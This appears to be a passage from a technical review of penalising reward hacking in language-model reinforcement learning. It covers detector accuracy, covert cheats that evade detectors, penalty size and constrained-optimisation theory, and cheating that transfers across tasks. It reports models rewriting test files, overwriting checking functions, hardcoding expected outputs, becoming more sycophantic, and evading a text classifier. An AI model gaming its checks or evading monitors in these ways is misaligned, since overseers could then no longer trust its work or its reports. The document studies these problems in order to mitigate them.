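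Wong and colleagues tested what happens when cheats don't vary in this way. They again used detectors with random errors, so that no way of cheating could escape detection more reliably than any other. One detector with 70% accuracy had a d − e of 0.4, compared with 0.41 for their coding probe and 0.64 for the judge. Going by expected reward, it should have done no better than the probe and worse than the judge. It did at least as well as either of them, both at limiting cheating and at preserving the model's coding ability. This is good evidence that the pattern of a detector's mistakes matters separately from their number.

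The runs penalised by a probe also followed the predicted sequence, and they match the claim about small penalties more closely than any other runs in the experiments. In all of them, the first cheats to spread were ones the probe would have missed before training. The probe lost more of its ability to detect cheating only after cheating had become the dominant behaviour. The standard penalty was too small for such a weak detector.

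When an agent finds a profitable cheat depends on chance, in practice as in the model. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) tried to predict when detectable cheating would become dominant in a training run. The initial cheating rate alone did not determine this, and the timing varied substantially even between repeats of the same run. The paper therefore predicts a range of possible times, using a simulator fitted to a handful of smaller runs. Screening the order of training tasks with the simulator identified orders that allowed training to run 96.6% longer without cheating. The discovery of covert cheats, which the paper did not study, may be even harder to predict.

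### Detectors that failed and detectors that held

The most dramatic detector failure occurred in the HACKTRACE experiments. Jiang and colleagues used several detectors as penalties, including a simple classifier that reads the text of the finished program. They measured each detector by its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen cheat as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest solution. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

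With a penalty weight of 10, the text classifier's AUC on the model's own passing solutions fell from 0.96 to 0.14 by update 240. Between updates 121 and 240, 46% of passing solutions in training were cheats, compared with 1.5% when HACKTRACE supplied the penalty. The classifier gave 339 of the 344 cheats a suspicion score below 0.5.

Other detectors remained accurate at the same penalty weight. The table gives their AUC on passing solutions, both on a stored test set and late in training, and the cheating share on new problems.

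| Detector used for the penalty | AUC on stored solutions | AUC in updates 121–240 | Share of passing solutions that cheated, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 0.982 | 0.14 | 19.8% |
| Seven features of the program | 0.983 | 0.99 | 4.7% |
| 22 features of the program and tests | 0.986 | 0.98 | 1.2% |
| HACKTRACE, later version | 0.993 | 0.89 | 0.5% |
| Self-report, more complete labels | 0.998 | 0.91 | 1.1% |

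All five looked excellent before training, and the text classifier scored only 0.001 lower than one that held up during training. A trainer comparing them on stored examples would have had no warning that the text classifier would fail.

An AUC of 0.14 means that the classifier usually scored honest solutions as more suspicious than cheats. The penalty therefore probably fell more heavily on honest work, and a larger weight would have made this worse. The penalty in this case was up to ten times the reward for passing. The case shows that a large penalty cannot make up for a failed detector, but it does not confirm that small penalties favour covert cheating.

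It is also less certain than it appears from the headline figures. The late cheats came mostly from a few of the eight runs, so the 95% intervals are wide, from 0.08 to 0.78 for the AUC and from 0.5% to 47.6% for cheating on new problems. The model predicts a split like this for a large penalty, with most runs staying honest and a few finding a cheat that the detector misses.

*Steering RL Training*, the earlier project by Wong, Engels and Nanda, offers weaker evidence. In runs where the agent started cheating, their detectors lost about 16 percentage points of accuracy between the first ten updates and the last ten. In the other runs, accuracy fell slightly or rose modestly. They caution that they had too few runs to conclude that the drop was connected with cheating or came from evasion.

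There are two further reasons for caution. First, the reported outcomes for each setting suggest that all the cheating runs with a probe or a language-model judge used screening, which leaves flagged attempts out of the update. Those runs therefore provide little evidence about the size of a penalty. Second, a detector's accuracy can fall without any evasion, simply because cheating becomes more common. A detector that catches 68% of cheats and wrongly flags 5% of honest work is 95% accurate when almost no attempts are cheats, but 79% accurate when 60% are, a drop of 16 points.

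The 2026 experiments by Wong and colleagues are stronger evidence that detectors can get worse. In three runs that used a judge in training, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges, not used in training, fell by between 30% and 34% on the same runs. A reserve judge would therefore have missed many of the same cheats. In the HACKTRACE experiments, a reserve detector would have worked much better, since HACKTRACE flagged 96% of the cheats that the text classifier missed.

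A detector can also weaken while it still suppresses cheating. Wong and colleagues trained a probe on examples from three earlier runs. When they repeated those runs with the probe as a penalty, its scores did not drift. In seven runs that presented the training problems in a different order, its scores drifted down by an average of 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the probe still suppressed cheating.

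### Cheating under weak penalties

In the HACKTRACE experiments, the runs with persistent cheating and a weak penalty did not produce the least detectable cheats. This is evidence against the idea that small penalties favour covert cheating in general.

| Detector and weight | Updates | Share of passing solutions that cheated | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HACKTRACE, 0.5 | 140–240 | 94.8% | 1.00 |
| Self-report, 0.5 | 140–240 | 40.9% | 0.96 |
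| Self-report, 1 | 140–240 | 37.5% | 0.99 |
| Self-report, 1 | 260–360 | 50.9% | 0.91 |

Under HACKTRACE at a weight of 0.5, nearly all passing solutions cheated, and the detector still separated them perfectly from honest ones, even though a cheat that escaped detection would have earned almost twice as much. The fall from 0.99 to 0.91 in the last two rows is in the expected direction, but it is small and based on at most eight runs.

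The agent may not have tried enough variants. In these runs it had made only 1,920 attempts by update 240, compared with about 102,000 in a full run of the 2026 coding experiments. But the text classifier failed within the same 1,920 attempts, so the number of attempts needed must depend heavily on the detector.

Wong and colleagues also found a weak tendency that runs against the claim. The more the penalty dominated the reward early in training, the further their probes' scores later drifted downward (a correlation of −0.24). With the smallest penalties, the agent had no need to escape the detector.

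If two cheats earn equal rewards, the less detectable one has an advantage equal to the penalty P times the difference in their detection rates. A larger penalty therefore makes evasion more valuable for as long as any cheating lasts. If the penalty is large enough to offset the gain from cheating, it also shortens that time. The worst penalty is one that is large compared with the reward but still too small to stop cheating, given the detector's error rate. It strongly favours covert cheats and leaves enough cheating in place for them to emerge.

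### When the detector changes too

A trainer can also update the detector as new cheats appear. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, did this while training a Qwen model for counselling and creative writing. The reward came from a preference model, a grader trained on human preferences. Every five training updates, another language model read 32 recent answers with their scores, looked for undesirable habits that the grader seemed to score highly, and could add one new penalty. A judge then deducted 0.5 from an answer for every listed habit it found.

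The method found 20 such habits in the counselling task. Rare ones disappeared within a few updates. The most common ones fell to low rates but persisted until the end. One habit, opening a reply with "Okay", grew to about 60% of replies in training without penalties. With the evolving list, it grew the same way until the list explicitly penalised it.

The model trained this way got lower scores from the preference model but higher scores on outside tests of quality. On a counselling benchmark it averaged 3.84 late in training, compared with 3.39 for the model trained without penalties. That comparison can't separate the benefit of updating the penalties from the benefit of having any. Most of these habits are also milder than rewriting a test file. The word "Okay", for example, is a problem only when it appears in most replies.

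Updating the penalties can miss a new habit while it is still rare. Baldo and colleagues accept a new penalty only if the habit appears in answers to at least two different prompts. A habit present in 1% of answers has about a 4% chance of appearing at least twice among 32, while one present in 10% has about an 84% chance. The reviewing model must also flag the habit as undesirable. Because the method drops a penalty once none of the sampled answers trigger it, a habit that has died out can return and go unpenalised until the reviewing model flags it again.

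## Repeated cheating and penalties treated as constraints

In the calculations so far, each attempt earned one reward and at most one penalty. An agent that works for hundreds of steps can collect the reward from the same cheat repeatedly, so the trainer has to count the penalty and the gain over the same period.

Reinforcement learning usually adds up rewards over time using a discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1. A reward that arrives t steps from now counts γᵗ times as much as one that arrives immediately. With γ at 0.99, a cheat that earns 1 at every step is worth

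1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 100.

If a cheat earns 1 per step and 100 in total, a single penalty of 50 doesn't offset it, even though the penalty is fifty times what the cheat earns in one step. If honest work earns nothing, the trainer needs either a single penalty above 100 or a penalty above 1 at every step. If honest work earns 0.4 per step, or 40 in total, these thresholds fall to 60 and 0.6, because the penalty only has to offset the extra gain from cheating.

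A delayed penalty must be larger because the agent discounts future rewards and penalties. Suppose cheating earns one point per step, honest work earns nothing, and the discount factor is 0.99. If the agent cheats for 100 steps and the trainer deducts the penalty at the end, the gain is worth about 63 points at the start, but each point of the penalty is worth only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. The penalty must therefore exceed about 173 points.

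Ending the attempt as soon as the detector flags it reduces the penalty the trainer needs. If the detector has a one-in-ten chance of catching the cheat at each step, cheating lasts ten steps on average and is worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.99 × 0.9), or about 9.2, instead of 100. Honest work that earns 0.4 per step is then better than cheating even without a penalty. If honest work earns only 0.05 per step, worth 5 in total, the trainer still needs a penalty of about 4.6.

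Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described an early case of repeated cheating in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players score by hitting targets along the course, and the game doesn't directly reward progress around it. The researchers had assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. Their agent instead made large circles in an isolated lagoon, repeatedly knocking over three targets by timing its movement to hit them just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored 20% more on average than human players.

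Suppose proper racing earned 100 per game and circling earned 120. To stop the circling with a penalty, a trainer would have had to deduct more than 20 over the game. With fifty circles per game, that is more than 0.4 per circle. A single deduction of 0.4 for entering the lagoon would have left circling at 119.6, still well above proper racing.

### Penalties that the agent gets back

A penalty can also fail because a later reward cancels it. Trainers often add rewards for progress towards a goal, a practice called reward shaping. In CoastRunners, the shaping reward for hitting targets changed the best policy from finishing the race to going in circles (DeepMind, 2020).

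In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell identified a kind of shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged. As Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explains, the trainer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential. A move from state s to state s′ then earns an additional

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a long series of moves, the discounted additions cancel in pairs:

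[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀).

Only the potential of the starting state remains, and the agent's choices don't affect it. Every policy's total reward changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same. If CoastRunners had rewarded progress this way, with the potential set by the boat's position on the course, going in circles would have gained nothing overall from the shaping.

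A trainer who wants to discourage cheating must avoid this kind of cancellation. In the time-zone task, suppose the potential is −P while the test file is altered and 0 otherwise. With P at 1,000 and γ at 0.99, altering the file subtracts 990 from the agent's reward, each further step with the file altered adds 10, and restoring it adds 1,000. Discounted to the moment of the alteration, these amounts add up to zero however long the file stays altered. So for any P, rewriting the tests brings the agent the same total discounted reward as it would without the penalty.

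A trainer could make a similar mistake by checking the test file only at the end of the attempt. An agent that had already collected its reward and restored the file would receive no penalty. For the penalty to change the best policy, the trainer should penalize altering the tests and keep the penalty in place even if the agent undoes the change.

Refunding penalties can create a new way to cheat. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, warns that every added shaping term gives the policy something new to exploit. Suppose the detector catches 80% of alterations to a file but every restoration, and the trainer imposes a penalty P for each detected alteration and refunds P for each restoration. Altering and restoring the file then earns the agent 0.2P on average, before discounting, and it can repeat the cycle to earn more.

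A refunded penalty can still delay cheating. Q-learning keeps an estimate of the future reward from each action in each state, and Wiewiora proved that potential-based shaping has the same effect on its learning as adding the potentials to the initial estimates. A refunded penalty of 1,000 is therefore equivalent to starting the estimates for the altered state 1,000 lower. The agent may avoid that state for the whole training run, even though cheating is still the best policy. GRPO doesn't produce this delay when it gives the whole attempt a single undiscounted score, because the penalty and the refund cancel before the update.

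### A limit on the cheating rate

Instead of choosing a penalty, a trainer can set a limit on how often the agent cheats and look for the policy with the highest reward within it. Suppose honest work returns 0.4 on average and cheating returns 1.0. If the agent cheats at a rate c, its expected return is

0.4 × (1 − c) + 1.0 × c = 0.4 + 0.6c.

With a 1% limit on cheating, the best available return is 0.406, and raising the limit by one percentage point raises that return by 0.006. Dividing 0.006 by 0.01 gives 0.6, the Lagrange multiplier of the limit. It measures the extra reward the agent could gain per unit of additional cheating.

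If a penalty of P for every cheat replaces the limit, the expected return falls by Pc to 0.4 + (0.6 − P)c. The best policy always cheats when P is below 0.6, which is the multiplier, and never cheats when P is above it.

If the penalty is instead proportional to the square of the cheating rate c, the return is 0.4 + 0.6c − Pc². This is highest when 0.6 = 2Pc, or c = 0.3 ÷ P (for P of at least 0.3).

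| P | Best cheating rate, penalty Pc | Best cheating rate, penalty Pc² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 60% |
| 0.7 | 0% | 43% |
| 3 | 0% | 10% |
| 30 | 0% | 1% |
| 300 | 0% | 0.1% |

The squared penalty never eliminates cheating because, when cheating is rare, the penalty is much smaller than the gain. At P = 3, an agent that cheats 1% of the time gains 0.006 from cheating and loses 0.0003 to the penalty. A trainer could introduce this weakness by making the penalty for each cheat proportional to c, the rate of cheating in the batch. If that penalty is P × c, cheating and honest work give the same reward at c = 0.6 ÷ P. This is twice the rate in the table's last column because the simple update ignores the effect of one cheat on the penalty for the others.

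### When a finite penalty is enough

Mathematicians call a penalty exact if some finite size of it gives the same solution as the limit it replaces. In *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods*, a chapter of their textbook on optimization, Nocedal and Wright state the conditions for this. The original problem is to minimise f(x) while keeping every gᵢ(x) at or below zero. The penalised problem drops the limits and minimises

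f(x) + μ × [the sum of all amounts by which x exceeds the limits].

Let x* be a strict local solution of the original problem, meaning that it satisfies the limits and is better than every other nearby point that satisfies them. Suppose also that x* meets the first-order conditions, under which no small permitted move improves f to first order and each limit has a multiplier. Then x* is a local minimum of the penalised problem whenever μ exceeds the largest multiplier.

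In the cheating example, f is the negative of the expected return and the only limit is on the cheating rate, so μ must exceed 0.6. Nocedal and Wright also show what happens below the threshold. To minimise x while keeping it at 1 or more, μ must exceed 1. With a smaller μ, the penalised function keeps falling as x decreases, so minimising it pushes x down without bound rather than to a point slightly below 1. The jump in the table from 0% cheating to 100% is the same effect, but it stops at 100% because a rate can't go higher.

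Han and Mangasarian (1979), in *Exact Penalty Functions in Nonlinear Programming*, prove the result for a wide class of penalties. The penalty must start rising at a positive, finite rate as soon as a limit is exceeded, which rules out squared penalties. The limits must also satisfy a technical condition called a constraint qualification, or the solution must satisfy a condition on second derivatives. They give an example that meets neither of the last two conditions. Only one point satisfies its limits, so that point is the solution, but no finite penalty keeps the minimum there, because a small enough move away improves the objective by more than it adds to the penalty. A suspicion score that barely rises for small amounts of cheating could cause the same problem.

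Both versions of the theorem above guarantee only a local minimum. Han and Mangasarian extend the guarantee to a global minimum when f and the limits are convex and some point is strictly within every limit. The cheating example meets these conditions if its limit is above zero, because the expected return and cheating rate both change in proportion to the probabilities. But training a language model changes network parameters, and the return is not a convex function of them. In that case, an adequate penalty can make honest work a local optimum without ensuring that training reaches it.

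### Adjusting the multiplier during training

A trainer rarely knows the multiplier in advance, since it depends on the agent's honest success rate. Constrained reinforcement learning finds it during training. The standard framework is the constrained Markov decision process, whose theory Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book. It adds a second quantity to the usual reward, a cost that the policy must keep below a threshold. If the cost is 1 for a flagged attempt and 0 otherwise, a typical method works as follows:

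1. Choose a limit ε on the flagged rate and a starting multiplier λ, often zero.
2. Collect a batch of attempts and measure the share that the detector flags.
3. Replace λ with λ + α × (flagged rate − ε), or with zero if the result is negative. The step size α is small.
4. Update the policy using the reward minus λ for each flagged attempt.
5. Repeat from step 2.

*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) adds the constraint to the reward as a penalty and adjusts the penalty's multiplier more slowly than the policy. According to *A Natural Actor-Critic Algorithm with Downside Risk Constraints* (2020), this method provably converges under standard assumptions. Those assumptions normally include step sizes that shrink towards zero.

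The method finds thresholds that a trainer would otherwise have to calculate. For the earlier detector, with d − e at 0.75 and an honest success rate of 0.4, the multiplier would settle near the threshold of 0.8. The method also adjusts to problems of different difficulty. In the earlier mix, the extra gain from cheating was 0.1 on the easy half of the problems and 0.9 on the hard half. With perfect detection and an overall cheating limit of 10%, the multiplier would rise to about 0.9. At that level, the agent has no reason to cheat on easy problems, and the limit allows it to cheat on only a fifth of the hard ones.

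The adjustment can overshoot. With a limit of 1% and α at 0.1, an agent that always cheats raises the multiplier by 0.099 per round, taking it past 0.6 in seven rounds. An agent that never cheats lowers it by only 0.001 per round. Under the simple update rule, with small steps and only two strategies, the multiplier oscillates indefinitely. Cheating stays rare until the multiplier falls below 0.6, then spreads and pushes it up again. The cheating rate averages 1% over a full cycle, but a run that ends while cheating is common produces a model that cheats far more often. *Evolving Constrained Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2023) cites a method that treats the multiplier's update as a control problem to prevent such oscillation. A KL penalty also damps the oscillation by making the cheating rate respond gradually to the multiplier.

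In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam and colleagues (2017) present an algorithm that, at each update, looks for the policy with the highest estimated reward among those close to the current policy and expected to satisfy the constraint. The theoretical version guarantees that each update improves the reward and satisfies the constraint, and the practical version does so approximately. *Fault Identification Enhancement with Reinforcement Learning (FIERL)* (2024) says that the algorithm outperforms fixed penalties. But Achiam and colleagues tested it on control tasks, using networks with thousands of parameters, far fewer than a language model has.

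In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) apply an adaptive multiplier to language models. They compare a model's answers before and after training on human preferences, and use the differences to reconstruct the reward that the training instilled. They then split this reward into features and look for those that contribute unusually large amounts to known examples of reward hacking. One of their four remedies retrains the model on the remaining features while limiting the average contribution of the suspect ones, typically to 10–20% of its original level. The multiplier rises when the contribution exceeds the limit and falls when it doesn't.

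Beigi and colleagues report that their remedies significantly reduced hacking while keeping the model's capabilities within 3% of the original. They tested the framework on problems such as excessive length and needless refusals, which differ considerably from rewriting a test file. They also describe the adaptive method as guaranteeing that hacking stays below the limit once training converges, but the guarantee covers only the features they identified. They report a precision above 90%, so most of what they flag is hacking, but precision doesn't measure how much hacking they miss.

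Any method of this kind limits the flagged rate, which can differ from the actual rate of cheating. If the agent cheats at a rate c, the flagged rate is dc + e(1 − c), where d is the detection rate and e is the false positive rate. With no false positives and a detection rate of 20%, a flagged rate of 1% corresponds to actual cheating of 5%. If the agent finds a cheat that the detector never catches, the flagged rate falls and the multiplier falls with it, while actual cheating can rise to 100%.

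False positives cause the opposite problem. If the detector flags 5% of honest work and the limit is 1%, even a completely honest agent exceeds the limit. At the step size used above, the multiplier keeps rising by at least 0.004 per round until the penalty on honest work makes it better for the agent to give up. The limit on flagged attempts must therefore be higher than the false-positive rate. With e at 5%, d at 80% and the limit at 6%, actual cheating settles at about 1.3%.

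### Raising a penalty gradually

A multiplier that starts at zero has to pass through a range where cheating still earns the agent more reward than not cheating. During that time, training encourages cheating, and any cheat that escapes the detector has an additional advantage. The same is true of a fixed schedule that raises the penalty gradually.

How much this matters depends on how quickly the trainer raises the penalty. Suppose cheating starts at 1% of attempts, the extra gain from cheating is 0.6, and shares change according to the replicator equation from the previous section. Suppose also that detection is perfect and the trainer raises the penalty steadily from zero.

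| Time for the penalty to reach 0.6 | Highest cheating rate |
|---|---|
| 1 unit | 1.3% |
| 10 units | 17% |
| 20 units | 80% |
| 30 units | 99% |

A penalty of 0.8 from the start would have made cheating decline immediately. If the trainer keeps raising the penalty at the same speed, cheating returns to 1% only when the penalty reaches 1.2, twice the threshold. In this simple model, a large enough penalty always reverses the rise in cheating.

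Recovery is less certain in real training. An agent that cheats most of the time gets little practice at honest work, so the extra gain from cheating may stay high or grow. At a cheating rate of 99%, about nine in ten groups of eight would contain only cheats, and an agent trained with GRPO learns nothing from such a group if the detector catches every cheat. Frequent cheating also gives the agent more chances to find a covert cheat, which may escape the larger penalty.

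The penalty experiments described earlier didn't compare a gradual increase with a full penalty from the start, so the size of these effects in language models is uncertain. A late penalty can still work, since Baldo and colleagues' penalties greatly reduced habits that had already become common.

Nocedal and Wright describe a similar danger in numerical optimization. Methods that use squared penalties often start with a small one because a large one makes the problem harder to solve. But if the penalty is too small, the search can move away from the permitted region. In one example, the penalized problem has no minimum when the penalty parameter is below 10. They recommend raising the penalty when violations aren't shrinking fast enough, and possibly returning to the starting point. For a language model, that would mean going back to a copy saved before cheating spread, because a larger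 penalty alone leaves the habit in place.

An adaptive method can avoid most of the danger by starting with a high multiplier. *Balancing Constraints and Rewards with Meta-Gradient D4PG* (2020) gives a typical algorithm, in which the multiplier starts at zero. If cheating begins below the limit, that multiplier stays at zero until cheating exceeds the limit. With the limit and step size used above, a multiplier that starts at 1 takes at least 400 rounds to fall to 0.6, and the agent can practise honest work during that time. Starting high also increases the penalty on honest attempts that the detector wrongly flags, so it makes most sense when false positives are rare.

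Solomon (1964), citing animal research by Nathan Azrin and William Holz, wrote that changing only the intensity of a punishment can change its effect on a rewarded behaviour, up to complete suppression. In their 1966 review, Azrin and Holz advised introducing punishment at full intensity, because animals exposed to gradually increasing punishment often kept responding at intensities that would have stopped them if introduced suddenly. The advice also suits someone training a learning agent, but for a different reason. Animals may get used to punishment, whereas under the simple update rule a penalty of 0.8 has the same effect on a given policy whether or not smaller penalties came first. A gradual increase matters for an agent because it learns to cheat while the penalty is still low.

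## What training on one task does to cheating on others

The thresholds so far assume that training can adjust each behaviour on each problem separately. In a neural network it can't, because the same parameters determine the answers to every problem. So an update that makes cheating less likely on one problem also changes how likely it is on others.

To a first approximation, one attempt changes the logarithm of the probability of any other answer, on any problem, by

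step size × advantage of the attempt × overlap.

The overlap is the inner product of two directions in parameter space, one that makes the attempt more likely and one that makes the other answer more likely. If the overlap is positive, penalising the attempt also makes the other answer less likely. If it is zero, the penalty doesn't affect the other answer, and if it is negative, the penalty makes that answer more likely. GRPO calculates advantages separately for each problem, but the updates all change the same parameters.

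Take the earlier agent that solves half of its problems nine times in ten and the other half one time in ten. At a penalty of 0.6, cheating earns 0.5 less than honest work on the easy problems and 0.3 more on the hard ones, so with separate parameters it would spread only on the hard ones. Now suppose that the agent cheats equally often on both, and that a push on one kind of problem carries over to the other at a fraction κ of its strength. The push towards cheating on the hard problems is then proportional to

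0.3 − 0.5κ.

If κ is above 0.6, cheating becomes rarer on the hard problems even though it still earns more than honest work there. At a penalty of 0.4, cheating earns 0.3 less than honest work on the easy problems and 0.5 more on the hard ones. Carry-over from the hard problems then makes cheating more common on the easy ones too if κ is above 0.6.

These effects may not last. As cheating becomes rare on the easy problems, there are fewer cheats to penalise, so training on those problems does less to reduce cheating on the hard ones. With a penalty of 0.6 and κ at 0.8, rare cheating on the hard problems starts to increase again once it is a third more common there than on the easy ones. The two rates continue to move together only at κ = 1, where the average success rate sets the penalty threshold at 0.5.

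### The same wrong answer on many problems

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, studied carry-over in a network with 101,706 parameters, small enough for them to calculate the probability of every answer. The task was to multiply two digits from 2 to 9, which gives 64 problems. The network chose among 100 two-digit answers, and for each problem the grader accepted the correct answer and one wrong one.

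The researchers varied u, the share of problems on which the grader accepts the same wrong answer. At u = 1/64, the grader accepts a different wrong answer on each problem. At u = 1, it accepts the same one, such as 37, on every problem. The grader's error rate is the same in both cases because it accepts exactly one wrong answer per problem.

Suppose the model's answers pass the grader at a rate V. A wrong answer such as 37 has an advantage of 1 − V on problems where the grader accepts it and −V on the rest. If the model gives this answer equally often on every problem and the pushes carry over completely, they add up to

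u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V.

Sharing therefore encourages the wrong answer when u is above the pass rate and discourages it when u is below. Since V rises during training, a wrong answer can spread at first and decline later. Li, Pandey and Chen derive a more general version that gives more weight to problems where the model already tends to give the wrong answer and the overlap is large. They caution that other effects of sharing are about as large, so the formula indicates the direction of the effect but not an exact threshold.

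The paper doesn't test a penalty for cheating, but the same sum can include one. With R at 1, f at 0, cheating still rare and a penalty P on every accepted wrong answer, the push is u(1 − P) − q, so P must exceed

1 − q ÷ u.

This is the basic condition when the cheat works on every problem. If the cheat works on only half of them and q is 0.4, the threshold falls from 0.6 to 0.2, because the problems where it fails also discourage cheating.

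Before training by reward, 12.8% of the accepted answers were wrong, averaged over problems. The table shows how this share changed under three training methods. The methods in the first two rows use Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter, and the method in the last row uses plain gradient steps.

| Training method | Change at u = 1/64 (percentage points) | Change at u = 1 (percentage points) | Suppression turns to amplification at |
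|---|---|---|---|
| Exact gradients, Adam | −10.4 | +2.8 | No clear point |
| GRPO, groups of eight | −10.3 | +66.3 | u = 0.27 |
| Exact gradients, plain steps | −7.7 | +86.7 | u = 0.07 |

In the first row, the ten runs at u = 1 ended with between 2% and 56% of accepted answers wrong, so the average increase of 2.8 points could be due to chance. To check whether sharing one network caused the effect of u, Li, Pandey and Chen gave each problem its own copy of the network and trained each copy only on that problem. The effect disappeared, and at u = 1 the copies answered 95.9% of problems correctly, compared with 84.0% for the shared network.

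The turning point of 0.27 under GRPO varies with the training setup. At the smallest of three step sizes, GRPO slightly reduced wrong answers on average even at u = 1. With Adam and large steps, a wrong answer that the grader accepted on only one problem became more common. But in every setting where training didn't break down, a higher u led to more cheating.

The model's starting habits also matter. In another experiment, the network started out giving the wrong answer about equally often on all problems, and sharing suppressed the wrong answer at every tested u below 1. A KL penalty can undo this benefit by holding the model near its starting behaviour. At u = 1/64, a KL coefficient of 0.3 kept the share of wrong answers at its starting level and reduced accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

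These results suggest that a detector's overall detection rate is a poor guide to its value. Li, Pandey and Chen compared two repairs to the grader. One removed a wrong answer that worked everywhere, and the other removed the same number of scattered errors. The first left the model 8 percentage points more accurate at the standard step size and 38 points more accurate at a larger one. If penalties behave like repairs, catching a cheat that works everywhere should help more than catching an equal number of one-off cheats. Rewriting a test file works on almost any programming problem, so its u is presumably close to 1, though nobody has measured u for a real language model.

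### When cheats resemble correct answers

Sharing also links different answers to the same problem. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive a condition for when cheating grows under a grader that gives cheats and correct answers the same reward. They divide answers into correct ones, accepted cheats and rejected ones. For each group, let g be the direction in parameter space that raises the logarithm of its total probability fastest, and let h be the share of accepted answers that are cheats. With exact gradients and very small steps, h grows exactly when

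(g(cheat) − g(correct)) · (g(correct) − g(rejected)) + h × |g(cheat) − g(correct)|² > 0.

The first term is positive if moving from rejected answers towards correct ones also favours cheats over correct answers. The second term is never negative and grows with h, so cheating can lead to more cheating. If the first term is −0.3 and the squared length is 1, the share of cheats, h, grows when it is above 30% and shrinks when it is below. In simulations with a simple policy, correctness improved throughout when h started at 10%, rose and then fell at 30%, and fell throughout at 50%.

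The researchers also trained Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, to replace six digits with six pairs of digits according to a rule. The grader checked only the last pair. Each prompt included a hint in which the last pair was right but at least one other pair was wrong, so copying the hint passed the grader. They first trained the model on a mixture of correct, copied and rejected answers, then ran 20 rounds of GRPO without a penalty.

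Acceptance rose from 69.5% to 99.4% while correctness fell from 30.5% to 2.2%, and all five runs showed the same pattern. This is consistent with the condition but doesn't show that sharing was the cause. Copied hints already made up 39.1% of answers at the start. Under the simple update rule, when two answers earn the same reward, the more common one becomes more common still, even if each has its own weight.

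Neither the condition nor those GRPO runs involve a penalty. Moya and colleagues also test a correction that uses audits, which reveal whether an accepted answer is correct. In the simulations where they audit every accepted answer, the simplest version of this correction is mathematically the same as subtracting a fixed penalty from every cheat. They tried only one penalty size, six times the reward.

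At the start of that simulation, correct answers, cheats and rejected answers each had a probability of one third. Correct answers and cheats shared a strong feature that rejected answers lacked. At first, the correction made both cheats and correct answers rarer, even though detection was perfect. Later, correct answers recovered while cheating stayed nearly constant.

The reported starting values make it possible to calculate what other penalties would have done at the first step.

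| How answers are represented | P must exceed this to make cheats rarer | P must stay below this to make correct answers more common |
|---|---|---|
| A separate weight for each answer | 0.5 | No limit |
| Shared features, as in the simulation | 1.26 | 4.07 |

At a penalty of 1, a cheat earns nothing while the average reward is one third, but cheating still spreads because rewarding correct answers strengthens the shared feature, which also makes cheating more likely. A penalty above 4.07 weakens that feature so much that correct answers become rarer too. The exact numbers are specific to this simulation, but it shows that a penalty can be too small even when cheating earns less than the average, and that a penalty can harm honest work even when none of it is mistaken for cheating.

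In the language model, the correction was scaled to the size of each ordinary update, so it doesn't correspond to any fixed P. Correctness reached 98.4% when every accepted answer was audited and 96.1% when a quarter were. Acceptance dipped early in four of five fully audited runs, but correctness didn't.

### Cheating where no penalty applies

Training a model to cheat on one task can make it cheat more on quite different ones. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), training a model to exploit a coding reward raised its rate of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, from 36.2% to 58.7%. Training it to exploit a reward through sycophancy raised its rate of cheating on code from 4.2% to 28.3%. Detectors transferred less well. A detector trained on sycophancy worked fairly well on needlessly long answers, and vice versa,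 with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.77. Transfer to or from coding gave AUCs of only 0.55 to 0.62, little better than guessing. A trainer may therefore be unable to use the old detector to penalise the new cheating, and must rely on the original penalty to reduce it too.

Countdown-Code, the arithmetic puzzle with an editable checking function, provides direct evidence that training on one task can affect cheating on others. Khalifa and colleagues took the Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct models they had trained with different penalties and gave them programming problems from HumanEval and LeetCode. They showed the models up to three tests per problem and kept other tests hidden. They then used a language model to judge which of the solutions that passed the visible tests involved cheating.

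| Model | Cheating share of passing solutions, HumanEval | Cheating share of passing solutions, LeetCode |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the puzzle, no penalty | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Trained on the puzzle, largest penalty (0.75) | 0.15 | 0.03 |

Larger penalties consistently led to less cheating on both collections, even though no penalty applied there. On the puzzles, this model had learned to overwrite the checking function, but on HumanEval it wrote the expected answers into its programs, which a check for altered files would miss. One problem was to find the largest number below n that divides n. Both visible tests used prime numbers, for which the answer is 1, and the model wrote a function that always returned 1.

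This is the best evidence here for the fourth meaning of stopping cheating, which concerns new tasks without a detector or a penalty. The penalty reduced cheating on such tasks but didn't end it. Before any of this training, the model's cheating share on HumanEval was 0.03, so the largest penalty prevented about two thirds of the increase but left the share five times as high as at the start. The basic condition can't predict these figures, because the model received no rewards on the new problems to make cheating there more or less common.

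The comparison also does not show whether the penalised models learned anything general about honest work. The model had hardly cheated before training by reward began, so the penalised models may only have had less practice at cheating. To separate these explanations, researchers could first let a model learn to cheat regularly, then penalise it for cheating on the puzzles and test whether it still cheats on other problems.

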